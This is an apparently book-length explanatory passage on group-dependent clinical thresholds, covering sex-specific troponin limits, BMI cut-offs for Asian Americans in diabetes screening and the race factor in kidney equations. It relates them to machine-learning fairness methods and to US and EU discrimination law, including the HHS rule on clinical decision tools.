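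*High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports that, among 1,126 patients at one UK centre, a more sensitive test with separate limits for women and men doubled the share of women diagnosed with a heart attack, from 11% to 22%. The High-STEACS trial then tried the same approach in 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals. The hospitals began with an older test and a single limit of 40 or 50 ng/L, then switched to the new test with limits of 16 ng/L for women and 34 ng/L for men. They were randomly assigned to switch early or late. Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout, so the researchers knew whom each test would have identified.

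Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) reported the results by sex in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*. The last three rows of the table cover all patients with heart injury according to the new test, before and after the switch.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart injury found by the old test | 3,521 (16%) | 5,068 (20%) |
| Heart injury found by the new test | 4,991 (22%) | 5,369 (21%) |
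| Had a procedure to open or bypass blocked arteries | 10% → 15% | 26% → 34% |
| Started on a statin | 11% → 16% | 22% → 26% |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year | 18% → 17% | 18% → 15% |

The new approach identified 1,470 more women and 301 more men. But after adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate of later heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths among women was 1.11 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33). The trial found no clear benefit for women after a year, though it could not rule out a small one.

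Several explanations are possible. The old test had already identified seven in ten of the women with heart injury, so a benefit limited to the others would barely affect the average. Among the newly identified women whose cases the researchers could classify, more than half had an injury that was not caused by poor blood supply, and no randomised trials show how to treat such injuries. Doctors also continued to treat women less than men. Even among patients with the classic type of heart attack, caused by a clot in a diseased artery, 35% of women had a procedure on their arteries after the switch, compared with 57% of men. Cardiovascular Business reported that two commentators, Jaffe and Hayes, believe a more accurate test cannot remedy such disparities if doctors do not act on the result.

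A year may also be too short, because treatments such as statins prevent heart attacks for many years. *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* followed the trial's patients for five years. Among patients identified only by the new test, fewer died or had a heart attack after the hospitals adopted it. But the hospitals changed the test and the limits at the same time, so the separate limits may not have caused the improvement.

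### What the lower limit added

The trial data roughly separate the effect of the new test from that of the lower limit for women. Of the 1,470 newly identified women, 569 had troponin levels above 26 ng/L, so the new test would have identified them even with the same limit for both sexes. The other 901 were identified because of the lower limit.

Within a year, 13.4% of these 901 women had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 13.0% of the 569 women with higher levels and 14% of the newly identified men. Among patients below the limit for their sex, 2% of women and 3% of men did. This is the best evidence for the lower limit for women, because it shows that those with levels of 16 to 26 ng/L were at serious risk.

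Results from other studies are more mixed. In *Sex Differences in the Prognostic Value of Circulating Biomarkers*, a 2025 study of patients with chest pain, women above a shared limit had 3.1 times the risk of women below it, while the ratio for men was 1.8, and separate limits did not remove this difference. These ratios compare women with women and men with men, so they do not show which sex had the higher absolute risk. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a Swedish study of 12,489 patients in which separate limits led to more diagnoses but had no clear effect on later cardiovascular events.

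The effect also depends on the test. For an older troponin T test, researchers had proposed limits of 14 ng/L for women and 22 for men in place of a shared limit of 19. According to *Using sex specific cutoffs for high sensitivity cardiac troponin T* (2020), the separate limits did not change sensitivity. They slightly increased false positives among women and reduced them among men. Mills and colleagues expect separate limits to matter more with the latest troponin T test, which measures low levels more precisely and whose limit for women is half the limit for men.

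The Canadian-led CODE-MI trial addresses the question that High-STEACS left open. It compares a lower limit for women with the shared limit, according to its design paper, *High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin—Optimizing the Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction/Injury in Women*. In early 2026, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* page listed the trial as active but no longer recruiting. A nationwide Danish trial at 22 sites is also studying the effect on men, who may be overdiagnosed under a shared limit, according to *Evaluating sex-specific troponin levels for diagnosing heart attacks*.

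Defining "normal" separately for each group can hide disease, for example when the groups are defined by age. Mills and colleagues write that troponin differs as much by age as by sex. Among patients with a possible heart attack, one in three of those over 75 has a raised level, compared with one in 20 of those under 50. Older people's levels are higher partly because more of them have heart or kidney disease, sometimes undetected. A higher limit based on what is usual at their age would reduce false alarms but could treat real illness as normal. Mills and colleagues call for more research before doctors adopt such limits.

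### A lower body mass index for diabetes screening

The American Diabetes Association recommends screening everyone aged 35 or over for diabetes. Adults aged 18 to 34 qualify if they have at least one other risk factor, such as high blood pressure, and a high enough body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The BMI cut-off is 23 for Asian Americans and 25 for everyone else, as *Clinical performance and health equity implications* explains.

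The number is lower because Asian Americans tend to develop diabetes at a lower BMI. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Lean Yet Unhealthy*, found a similar pattern for metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that often precedes diabetes and heart disease. Asian American adults had a higher risk of it than white adults with the same BMI.

Let r<sub>g</sub>(x) be the risk of diabetes for someone in group g with a BMI of x, and suppose screening is worthwhile once the risk reaches t. The right cut-off for each group is then the BMI x<sub>g</sub> at which

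r<sub>g</sub>(x<sub>g</sub>) = t.

Suppose the risk threshold t is 4%, which white adults reach at a BMI of 25 and Asian Americans at 23. A shared cut-off of 25 would exclude Asian Americans with a BMI of 24, whose risk is above 4%, while including white adults whose risk is exactly 4%. Separate BMI cut-offs give both groups the same risk threshold. Someone who believes that patients with equal risks should be treated equally therefore has a reason to support separate cut-offs.

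The two cut-offs equalise risk only roughly. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* compared white adults with Chinese, Filipino and South Asian adults in one US health system. The study used lower BMI ranges for the Asian groups, but diabetes and prediabetes were still more common in those groups at every weight level. In the healthy range, the combined rate was about three times as high among Asian women as among white women, and about twice as high among Asian men as among white men. These averages over a range do not give the risk at the cut-off itself, but they suggest that 23 may still be too high. Diabetes was also much more common among Filipino and South Asian adults than among Chinese adults, so a single cut-off for all Asian Americans cannot be right for each of these groups.

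The screening rule uses ethnicity a second time by counting membership of a racial or ethnic minority as one of the other risk factors. A 25-year-old Asian American with a BMI of 23 therefore qualifies automatically, whereas a white person of the same age needs a BMI of 25 and another risk factor. The blood tests that follow use the same diagnostic cut-offs for everyone, so a mistake at the screening stage usually leads to no more than a needless blood test.

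Even with a lower cut-off, BMI is a poor predictor of gestational diabetes, which begins in pregnancy. *Screening and Prognostic Performance of Pre-Pregnancy BMI for Predicting Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, a 2026 review covering mainly East Asian women, found that lowering the cut-off from 25 to 23 raised the share of cases detected from about 31% to 47%. The lower cut-off also wrongly flagged 29% of the women without the condition. The estimate for the higher cut-off comes from only three studies, whose results varied widely.

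### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Healthy kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Doctors usually use a patient's creatinine level, age and sex to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and a lower number means worse kidney function. In the studies behind a widely used 2009 equation, Black participants had higher measured filtration rates, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

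This factor could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. With the factor, a Black patient's eGFR reached 20 only when the same equation would have given an otherwise identical non-Black patient 17.3.

Critics objected to using race as a biological input. Race is a social category, and people whom a hospital records as Black differ widely in ancestry, diet and muscle mass. The equation raised the estimate by 15.9% for all of them, and a patient with one Black and one white parent could get either result depending on which box someone ticked. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes both sides as appealing to science. Some experts thought that dropping race would sacrifice accuracy to politics, while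 others thought that a yes-or-no race variable that ignored ancestry and social conditions had no scientific merit.

In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended an equation that does not use race. The equation's developers had refitted the whole formula instead of just deleting the race factor, so results changed for everyone. The table shows the results of both equations for a 60-year-old man at two creatinine levels.

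| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation: not Black | 2009 equation: Black | 2021 equation: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| 3.3 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.6 |

A Black man with a creatinine level of 3.5 can start accruing waiting time under the new equation but could not under the old one. A man who is not Black and has a level of 3.3 qualified under the old equation but does not yet qualify under the new one. The change also affects patients whose eligibility stays the same, because donated kidneys are scarce and a patient who gains waiting time moves ahead of others.

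Estimates based on creatinine were still inaccurate under the new equation. When its developers compared both equations with directly measured filtration rates, the old one overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, so it now tends to bring care forward instead of delaying it. For other patients, the estimates became less accurate. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle than creatinine does, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups without using race.

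### After the race coefficient

US transplant programmes had to use a race-neutral equation for new registrations from July 2022. The rule did not at first cover Black patients already on the waiting list, who might have joined earlier under the new equation. A 2023 rule let them reclaim the lost waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment* concludes that a policy change is not enough to give Black patients equal access to transplants.

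A lower eGFR can also restrict a patient's treatment, because some drugs need a smaller dose or become unsafe when the kidneys work badly. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* examined this for diabetes drugs in 2025, using the records of 300 Black patients and a simulation of 10,000 more. The new equation had little effect on doses or on who could take the drugs. This may not hold for other drugs, which have different safety limits.

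*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a 2026 study of a multiethnic population in Europe, found that the two equations agreed almost perfectly overall. The new equation led to more diagnoses of kidney disease among people of African descent, but it did not improve the diagnosis of disease or the prediction of cardiovascular risk in the population as a whole. As with troponin, extra diagnoses help patients only if they lead to useful treatment.

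The main reasons for removing race from the kidney equation are therefore that race is a poor proxy for biology and that delayed care harms patients. The first also applies to the BMI rule, since "Asian American" covers groups with very different risks. But using a crude category did more harm in the kidney equation, because the race factor kept some patients from a scarce treatment, while the BMI rule offers more people a cheap blood test.

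### Three purposes of a group-dependent cut-off

A group-dependent rule can correct a measurement, equalise risk at the cut-off or equalise error rates.

| Purpose | What the rule makes equal | Clinical example | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a measurement | The bodily state that a given result represents | Kidney equation with race; troponin limits | Group as an input, recalibration for each group, decoupled classifiers |
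| Equalise risk | The risk of patients at the cut-off | BMI for diabetes screening | Separate thresholds on a miscalibrated score |
| Equalise error rates | The share of ill patients missed or healthy patients flagged | Troponin limits, among healthy people only | Separate thresholds chosen for equal sensitivity or false positive rates |

Troponin appears twice because its limits are based on the idea that the same level is more abnormal in a woman than in a man, but they are set by a method that equalises the false positive rate in healthy volunteers. This method does not equalise sensitivity, or the false positive rate among patients who arrive with chest pain. The medical case for the limits depends on whether women and men just above their respective limits face similar risks, as they roughly did in High-STEACS.

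A direct test of kidney filtration makes a race factor unnecessary, and a model that predicts diabetes accurately for each patient makes two BMI cut-offs unnecessary. But equalising error rates can require separate thresholds even when every patient's score is correct.

Suppose 100 Asian Americans have undiagnosed diabetes and 60 of them have a BMI of 23 or more. Screening at a cut-off of 23 would then have a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it would find 60% of cases. If 100 more people with undiagnosed diabetes joined the group, all with a BMI above 30, sensitivity would rise to 80%. A rule that had to keep sensitivity at 60%, to match another group, would now need a higher cut-off. An Asian American with a BMI of 23 would no longer be screened, although their own risk had not changed.

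Many machine-learning proposals have the same purpose as the kidney equation or the BMI rule. Ustun and colleagues' decoupled classifiers let a laboratory value count differently in each group, and Pfohl and colleagues' threshold adjustments make a miscalibrated score correspond to the same real risk for everyone. Established medical practice is a precedent for these proposals, and they share its difficulties with crude categories and small groups. The thresholds that Hardt and colleagues designed to equalise error rates have a much weaker precedent, because none of the three clinical practices withholds care from a patient in one group while giving it to a patient in another with the same known risk, simply to make the groups' error rates match.

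Machine learning may also replace some existing cut-offs. *Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* describes CoDE-ACS, a model that turns troponin results into a score for the probability of a heart attack. Of 10,286 patients, 15% scored 61 or more and were classed as high-risk, and 71% of those had a heart attack. A conventional rule based on changes in troponin classed 10% as high-risk, of whom 67% had one. The researchers also evaluated the model separately in women and men. If such a score is calibrated for both sexes, a hospital can apply the same threshold to everyone.

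## What discrimination law says about group-dependent rules

Many hospitals use a lower troponin limit for women than for men, but a US employer that set a lower pass mark for women on a written test would break federal law. Whether a group-dependent rule is legal depends on the country, the trait, the kind of decision and the reason for the rule. Petersen and colleagues note that nondiscrimination law applies to medical machine learning but that its exact consequences are far from worked out. Courts have decided few cases about algorithms, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about job tests, pensions and university admissions.

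### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. It includes neutral-looking requirements adopted in order to discriminate, and Lipton and colleagues give the example of literacy tests for voters. The motive need not be hostile. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, saying it wanted to protect their future children. The Supreme Court held that this was still disparate treatment.

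Disparate impact is the unjustified adverse effect of a neutral practice on a protected group. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black than white workers. The company could not show that either requirement predicted how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held the requirements illegal without asking whether the company meant to discriminate.

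Treatment disparity is the technical term for a rule's use of the sensitive attribute as an input, and it differs from both legal concepts. A literacy test has no treatment disparity, but officials who adopt one to exclude Black voters commit disparate treatment. Lawyers disagree about whether using the attribute for a benign purpose is also disparate treatment.

The same hospital can face opposite complaints under the two doctrines. In the running example, a shared threshold of 0.5 finds a much smaller share of the ill patients in group B than in group A. If the groups are ethnic groups, patients in B could complain of disparate impact. If the hospital lowers B's threshold to 0.3, patients in A who score 0.3 could complain of disparate treatment.

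### The legal objection

The case against group-dependent rules has three premises:

1. The rule takes a protected trait as an input.
2. Two people who are alike in every other respect can therefore get different decisions.
3. The law forbids this unless there is a specific justification.

The first premise is true of both group-specific thresholds and decoupled classifiers, which need each patient's group at the moment of decision, but not of everything a designer might do about group differences. Pauline Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, points out that building a model takes many steps, and that a designer can take race into account at some of them without discriminating against anyone. For example, a hospital might use race to check whether its training data leaves out some patients, or which of two models works badly for Black patients. Kim criticises scholars who go straight to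 the law of affirmative action, because that assumes the designer has discriminated and must justify it.

Kim's argument helps a hospital that uses ethnicity to discover a bad model and then replaces it with a better one for everybody. It helps less when a hospital uses separate thresholds, because a patient's own ethnicity can then change the decision about that patient. Methods that use the attribute only in training fall in between. The separate thresholds for each X-ray view described earlier avoid the first premise, since the hospital never needs to know the patient's race.

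### Are the two patients really alike?

US courts often test for disparate treatment by asking whether the decision would have changed if the person's trait had been different. The Supreme Court used this test in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who fired gay and transgender workers. Group-specific thresholds fail this test for every patient who scores between the two thresholds.

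A rule that treats groups differently can be illegal even if the statistics behind it are accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average and so draw more from it. Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Supreme Court held that the department had broken employment law, because many women die sooner than the average man and the law protects individuals.

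In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues that the law restricts group-dependent rules less than many designers assume. She distinguishes between using race to generalise about a person and using it to interpret other facts about them. Suppose a laboratory value indicates danger in men but is normal in women. A model that doesn't use sex treats the value the same way for both, although their risks differ. In Hellman's view, using sex to interpret the value is not necessarily the kind of classification the law forbids.

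That distinction is hard to apply to a real decoupled classifier, which usually does both. A separate logistic regression for each group has its own weights, which change what the measurements mean, and its own constant, which adds the same amount to every member's total, much as the pension fund charged every woman the same extra percentage. A court that followed *Manhart* could accept the weights and still object to the constant.

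Hellman's argument also gives little support to thresholds that equalise error rates on a calibrated score, because they treat patients with the same risk differently. Hellman thinks an unequal balance of false positives and false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, but the second premise holds even if that suspicion is right, because patients with the same risk are alike in the respect that matters most for the test.

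### What can justify different treatment

Whether the third premise holds depends on the trait that defines the groups. Under the US Constitution, a government body's classification of people by race must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a rule that uses race no more than necessary. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies the same standard to private institutions that take federal money, as nearly all US hospitals do. A public hospital that classifies patients by sex needs what the Supreme Court calls an "exceedingly persuasive" justification, but the Court accepts that physical differences between women and men can provide one. Classification by age needs only a rational basis under the Constitution.

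In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warn that courts will probably treat many fairness methods as affirmative action, and that the Supreme Court's university cases rejected formal, numerical weights for race. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court struck down a University of Michigan policy that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 of the 100 points that guaranteed admission. A separate threshold is arithmetically equivalent to such a bonus, because lowering one group's threshold by 0.1 gives the same decisions as adding 0.1 to the score of everyone in that group.

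Ho and Xiang see a better precedent in government contracting cases, where courts have allowed numerical remedies for discrimination that the institution itself took part in. The size of the adjustment must match the institution's own responsibility. A hospital might use this argument if its doctors had failed to diagnose many ill patients in one ethnic group and its model had learned from those records. The hospital would need to know how many cases its doctors missed and why, which hospitals seldom know.

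Jason Bent is more optimistic in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020). He concludes that both employment law and the Constitution can permit race-aware design, at least where it reduces the effects of past discrimination. Ho and Xiang, Bent, Hellman and Kim all wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on university admissions, which strengthened the pessimistic view.

### Different cut-offs on employment tests

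US employment law contains the most explicit ban on group-specific thresholds. During the 1980s, many state employment offices tested job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery and reported each person's rank within their own racial group, a practice critics called race-norming. A Black applicant who did better than 70% of Black test-takers received the same result as a white applicant who did better than 70% of white test-takers, even if their raw scores were far apart.

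Congress ended the practice with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban has no exception for a test that underestimates one group's ability, so an employer cannot defend a lower cut-off by proving that it makes the test more accurate. The ban does not mention age or disability.

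A federal appeals court has nevertheless allowed different physical standards for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a male trainee at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did 29 push-ups when men needed 30 and women needed 14. The court held that an employer may set different numbers if they reflect physiological differences and demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. This reasoning resembles the medical case for separate troponin limits, but it would not justify different cut-offs for ethnic groups on a written test.

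*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerns what an employer may do after a test produces unequal results. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. A group of firefighters, all but one of them white, sued because they had lost their chance of promotion.

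The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Unequal pass rates alone are not enough. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally good test with a smaller racial disparity. The Court added that an employer may still consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it.

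Scholars disagree about how far this restricts changes to an algorithm. Kroll, Huey and colleagues warned in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that *Ricci* could make it risky to correct a model after its unequal results appear. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, whereas an employer who audits a model and revises it for future applicants takes away no result that anyone has earned. Kim's reading fits the Court's remark about test design, but it supports choosing a better model for everyone, not setting a separate cut-off for each race.

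Bent argues that algorithmic affirmative action should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on race-norming. The argument is more convincing for a constraint built into training than for group-specific thresholds, because the 1991 Act explicitly bans different cut-off scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so they could not legally set thresholds by race, as the profit-maximising lender in Hardt and colleagues' experiment did.

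### The US rule on clinical decision tools

Health care has no equivalent ban on different cut-offs. The main statute is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule that applies Section 1557 to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The term covers anything that supports a clinical decision, from a neural network to a paper flowchart, but not billing, staffing and scheduling tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions.

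Under 45 CFR 92.210, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that take race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The prohibition took effect in July 2024 and the other two requirements in May 2025.

Group-specific thresholds and decoupled classifiers fall under these duties because both use a listed trait, but the rule does not forbid them outright. HHS expects more from a large hospital with its own technical staff than from a small practice, and it considers whether the hospital has altered a tool or used it as the developer intended. A hospital that adds its own ethnic thresholds to a purchased model would therefore draw more attention than one that uses the model as supplied. The hospital remains responsible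 even if an outside company built the tool.

The rule's commentary calls race "highly suspect" but says that age is more likely to have a clinical purpose, so a hospital may be able to justify using age by showing that evidence-based practice supports it. The commentary gives no comparable guidance on sex. A hospital that sets separate troponin limits for men and women would have good medical grounds for doing so, but the commentary does not explicitly approve the practice.

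Some respondents to the draft rule asked HHS to exempt tools designed to improve care for disadvantaged groups, but HHS declined. The commentary says that hospitals may use tools that identify and address health disparities as long as this is not prohibited discrimination. This leaves open whether a lower threshold for one ethnic group is allowed.

HHS's main example of a discriminatory tool is the old kidney equation with its race factor. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from HHS's civil rights office, would require a hospital that kept the equation to make sure that a patient recorded as Black did not miss a referral they would have got if recorded as non-Black.

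If HHS applied the same test to white patients, it would count against a lower threshold for a minority group. A white patient who scores just below the general threshold misses a referral that the hospital would have offered if it had recorded the patient as a member of the minority. The letter does not discuss this case. The kidney equation gave Black patients worse access to care based on inaccurate estimates, whereas a lower threshold that corrects an underestimate would make access depend more closely on real risk.

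### Why hospitals find the rule hard to follow

*The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2026) examines what the rule demands in practice. It points out that both kinds of error can deny a patient a benefit, since a patient with a false negative misses treatment and one with a false positive gets treatment that does only harm. When groups have different base rates, no imperfect tool can equalise both error rates and predictive value. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups, with base rates of 20% and 50%. Half of the patients it flags in the first group are ill, compared with 80% in the second. Either group could object, and the rule does not specify which difference counts as discrimination.

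La Cava and colleagues list group-specific thresholds as one way to reduce disparate impact when known risk factors cannot explain a difference between groups. They also warn that the rule may discourage such thresholds. A hospital has to identify and monitor only the tools that use a protected trait, so developers may drop race or sex from a model even if this makes its predictions worse. This duty also would not have covered the spending-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it did not use race.

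Their main recommendation is to choose which tools to audit by the outcomes those tools affect, not just by their inputs. Hospitals should start with outcomes that already differ between groups, such as emergency department waiting times. Developers should explain how a tool's error rates and predictive value differ between groups, and which errors do the most harm, so that hospitals can compare the tool with alternatives.

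La Cava and colleagues also want a federal body to convene experts to write a standard implementation guide. It would tell hospitals how often and how thoroughly to audit their tools, and would offer some legal protection to those that followed it. Such a guide is clearly needed, because the task force on the kidney equation took ten months to review one tool, while HHS assumed that an organisation could review all its tools in an hour.

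Auditing is harder still because the rule also covers combinations of traits, and some of the resulting groups are small. La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital into 270 groups by sex, race, age and language. Only about 65% of the groups were large enough to reveal a difference between outcome rates of 20% and 50%, and 20% were large enough to reveal one between 40% and 50%.

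### The retreat from disparate impact

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210, the provision on decision tools, among those affected, and it confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS would normally have to propose a change and invite comments before repealing the section. It had not done so by December 2026, so hospitals still have both duties.

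Federal enforcement has changed much more than the text. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. HHS did the same in July 2026, saying that the old provisions encouraged hospitals and universities to make decisions by race to avoid trouble with regulators. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

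The July rule also removed a provision that bears directly on group-specific thresholds. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the old regulations let a funded programme give special consideration to race to reach groups it was not serving adequately. Before the change, a hospital with a lower threshold for an underserved ethnic group could have cited this provision in its defence, though the defence might have failed under strict scrutiny.

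Patients cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals may sue under it only for intentional discrimination. The July change does not apply to Section 1557, and courts have disagreed about whether that statute allows disparate impact claims about race. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 follows a disparate impact model. La Cava and colleagues expected most lawsuits over clinical tools to be about disparate impact, which now looks less likely for lawsuits about race.

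In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact liability into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so an executive order cannot abolish it and workers can still sue. For a US hospital, though, the legal risk of using a shared threshold that finds fewer of the ill patients in one ethnic group has fallen, while the risk of using a separate threshold to close that gap has risen.

### *Students for Fair Admissions* and clinical algorithms

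In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina broke the law by considering applicants' race. It found that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure and that race worked against some applicants because places were limited. It also found that the policies relied on stereotypes and had no end date. The Court criticised the racial categories too, noting that "Asian" grouped South Asian and East Asian applicants together.

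No court appears to have applied the decision to a clinical algorithm. A hospital could argue that its case is different because it can measure whether using ethnicity makes predictions more accurate, and because referring one patient often takes nothing from another. The second reason fails when places are scarce. The Court's criticism of the categories also applies in medicine, for example to the BMI cut-off for Asian Americans.

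The nearest case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when antiviral drugs were in short supply and New York State told doctors to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor for severe illness, which could give a patient higher priority. White residents sued. Federal courts dismissed their cases because the plaintiffs had not shown that the guidance harmed them, so the courts never decided whether it was legal. When the Supreme Court declined to hear one of the cases in 2023, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote that the Court should promptly review any future use of race to ration treatment.

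Federal officials are already applying Section 1557 to race-conscious decisions in medical education. In September, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. The finding does not concern clinical tools, but the same office would handle a patient's complaint about a hospital's ethnicity-specific threshold under the same two statutes.

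### Discrimination law in the European Union

EU law also has two categories, direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means putting a group at a disadvantage through a neutral rule. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination is allowed only under a few specific exceptions.

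The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care. One of its exceptions is for jobs in which ethnicity is a genuine requirement, so it doesn't apply to a hospital choosing which patients to refer. Another lets member states take "positive action" to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. Because this exception is addressed to member states, a hospital acting alone might need a basis in national law. The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted positive action narrowly in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men.

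Sex discrimination law is more accommodating in medicine. According to the preamble to the 2004 directive on goods and services, differences in health care that result from physical differences between women and men are not discrimination, because the two are not in comparable situations. Separate troponin limits fit this description well. But in *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers set different prices for women and men on the basis of accurate statistics.

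The Racial Equality Directive has no similar passage about health care, but it uses the same phrase, "comparable situation". A hospital could argue that two patients with the same score are not comparable if the score is known to underestimate risk in one patient's ethnic group. The argument is plausible but untested, and it fails if the score is calibrated within each group.

In the EU, too, a model may still discriminate directly after ethnicity is removed from its inputs. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that this can happen when the model relies on a close proxy for a protected trait. If courts agree, a designer could not avoid the stricter rules on direct discrimination just by replacing ethnicity with something that reveals it.

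A hospital also needs permission to use the data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data about ethnicity and health, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process the restricted data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

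In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this provision with a new Article 4a, which would extend the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. Developers who rely on the permission have to check which text is in force. Both texts allow organisations to use ethnicity to find and fix bias, but neither creates an exception to the ban on direct discrimination.

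This suits a developer who uses ethnicity to test or retrain a model, but not a hospital that applies a group-specific threshold, because the hospital needs every new patient's ethnicity for as long as it uses the rule. The hospital would have to rely on another provision, such as the GDPR's exception for medical diagnosis and treatment.

### A lower referral threshold for one ethnic group

Suppose a hospital refers patients to a specialist when their risk score is at least 0.25, but uses a threshold of 0.20 for one ethnic group. A patient from that group with a score of 0.22 gets a referral, and anyone else with the same score does not. The hospital might do this because the score underestimates that group's risk, and a score of 0.20 corresponds to a real risk of 25%. Or the score might be calibrated for every group, and the hospital might want to find the same share of each group's ill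 patients.

| Law | The score underestimates the group's risk | The score is calibrated and the aim is equal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| US employment law, if an employer used such cut-offs on a job test | Illegal | Illegal |
| US Constitution and Title VI | Uncertain, and probably subject to strict scrutiny | Very probably illegal |
| Section 1557 and its rule on decision tools | Possibly legal with strong evidence, but the hospital must identify the tool and reduce the risk of discrimination | Hard to defend |
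| EU law | Arguably legal, because the patients are not in comparable situations | Probably direct discrimination, unless national law authorises it as positive action |

An employer would lose in both cases because the 1991 Act bans different cut-offs whatever the reason. A US hospital has a reasonable argument only in the first case. It could show that the patients it refers from each group have an actual risk of at least 25%, and that a shared threshold would turn away some patients in one group while referring others at the same risk. A court might still ask why the hospital had not corrected the score without using ethnicity, since strict scrutiny requires the hospital to consider alternatives. In the second case, the hospital would have to explain to a patient with a 22% risk why it refers other people with the same risk but not them.

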